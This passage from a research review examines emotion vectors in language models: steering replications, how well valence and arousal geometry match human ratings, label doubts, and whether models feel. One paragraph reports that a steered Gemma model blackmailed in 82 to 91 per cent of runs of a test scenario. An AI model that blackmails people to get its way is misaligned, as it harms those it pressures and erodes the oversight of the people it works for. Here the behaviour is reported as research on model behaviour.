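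The steering result did not replicate. Only 3 of 35 vectors changed preferences in the expected direction, and those changes were tiny. The positive vector "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, while "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong reports an inverted correlation (r = −0.96) and attributes it to Llama's safety training, which might make positive steering reduce the model's preference for harmful activities. The choice of layer may also explain the result, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering affected preferences strongly only in Claude's middle layers, while Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through Llama. Hong also used a different list of emotions. Three of the six words at the extremes of the ranking ("soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted") aren't among the original 171.

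Other reproductions focused on how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, they differ most along a direction that corresponds to valence (how pleasant people find an emotion), and next most along one that corresponds to arousal (how intense they find it). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) looked for this pattern in a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had never been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) had two small models each read stories written by both. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

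| Source | Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
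| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicated well, although the last four rows look somewhat stronger because they give the best result from any layer. Arousal did not replicate well, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because the correlation of 0.67 appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. In both small models, the arousal results depended on which model had written the stories.

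This arrangement is weak evidence that the vectors follow emotions rather than words. Hollowell found much of it in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context. Valence already had a correlation of 0.48 in these embeddings, and arousal had 0.18. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the arrangement surprising, and expected that a simple model of word meanings might produce something similar.

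A third project, *Gemotions*, used Gemma 4 31B and stories written by another Google model. It also found a valence direction, but its second direction separated stubborn and spiteful states from peaceful and nostalgic ones instead of intense from mild. In a blackmail scenario, the steered model's blackmail rate ranged from 82 per cent with "calm" added to 91 per cent with "calm" subtracted. *Gemotions* calls this a demonstration of causal influence, which is too strong, because with 100 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large somewhat less than one time in ten.

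The same project gives a reason to doubt how selective such vectors are. Averaged over 5,000 samples of general text, the most active vectors were "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate". Over 5,000 samples of conversations with chatbots, the top three were the same, with almost the same values. Both collections are unlikely to be full of lonely and desperate people, so the vectors probably contain something common to most text. A monitor would need to compare their activity with this background level.

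### Fiction, labels and the model's own categories

All these vectors come from text that a language model wrote on request, so Hollowell limits the findings to how Gemma represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". Sofroniew and colleagues offer two findings against the worry that their vectors are about stories. Vectors built from dialogues gave similar results, and when they steered the model and asked "What just happened?", it didn't invent events from the stories. This makes it unlikely that the vectors encode whole plots. But a model wrote the dialogues too, so both sets of vectors may reflect how it portrays emotion. Vectors from diaries or letters by people who were really afraid would be a better comparison.

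We also can't tell what a vector tracks just from the tokens that activate it most. Hollowell found that at least 52 per cent of the vectors were most active on tokens that express no concept by themselves. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, activation peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors aren't simple word detectors. It isn't much evidence that they fail to track emotion, since earlier research found that models often gather the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names.

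The researchers also chose the categories themselves, and averaging activations over stories will give a vector for any word, whether or not the model has a separate state for it. In *Gemotions*, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.974, so they probably represent the same state. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted Claude's vectors into ten groups, the group they called "Fear and Overwhelm" had 41 members, including "amazed", "disgusted" and "puzzled". The model may have a broad state for being shaken by events, which people would divide into several emotions.

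"Desperate" is an especially doubtful label. Running low on tokens has no exact human counterpart, and the vector might track a goal becoming harder to reach, even when nobody feels desperate. Researchers could test this with one scenario in which someone is failing to solve a puzzle but doesn't care, and another in which a grieving person desperately wants something but isn't pursuing any goal. If the vector were active in the first and inactive in the second, "blocked goal" would be a better label.

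### A concept of fear and a feeling of fear

A feature can track fear perfectly in text without anything being afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". They do say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and caused by its representations of emotion concepts. They think these matter for predicting what the model will do, whether or not it has any experience.

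Sofroniew and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution about concluding that the model feels emotions. The present-speaker vector for fear works the same way for the assistant, the user and a character in a story. A novelist can similarly use one understanding of fear to write many characters without being afraid. The vectors also follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad while reading something cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues add that whether an emotion persists may be the wrong test for a language model, because it can refer back to earlier text at any point.

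In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object even to the word "functional". They argue that an emotion reorganises how a person thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, while Claude's vectors only change what it writes. They also point out that brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions, so a consistent fear vector looks to them more like a learned *concept* of fear than an emotion.

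The second argument supports the claim that the vectors track concepts, but it overstates the vectors' consistency. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the individual cases differ. The first argument relies on the model performing the same sequence of computations for every token. But the weight the model gives each earlier word depends on its activations, so a "desperate" vector could in principle narrow what the model attends to. Researchers could measure this by steering the model and recording which parts of the prompt it draws on. Goldenberg and Gross would count lasting changes of this kind across several of the model's processes as evidence of emotion. They don't require conscious feeling, so even that result would leave open whether the model feels anything.
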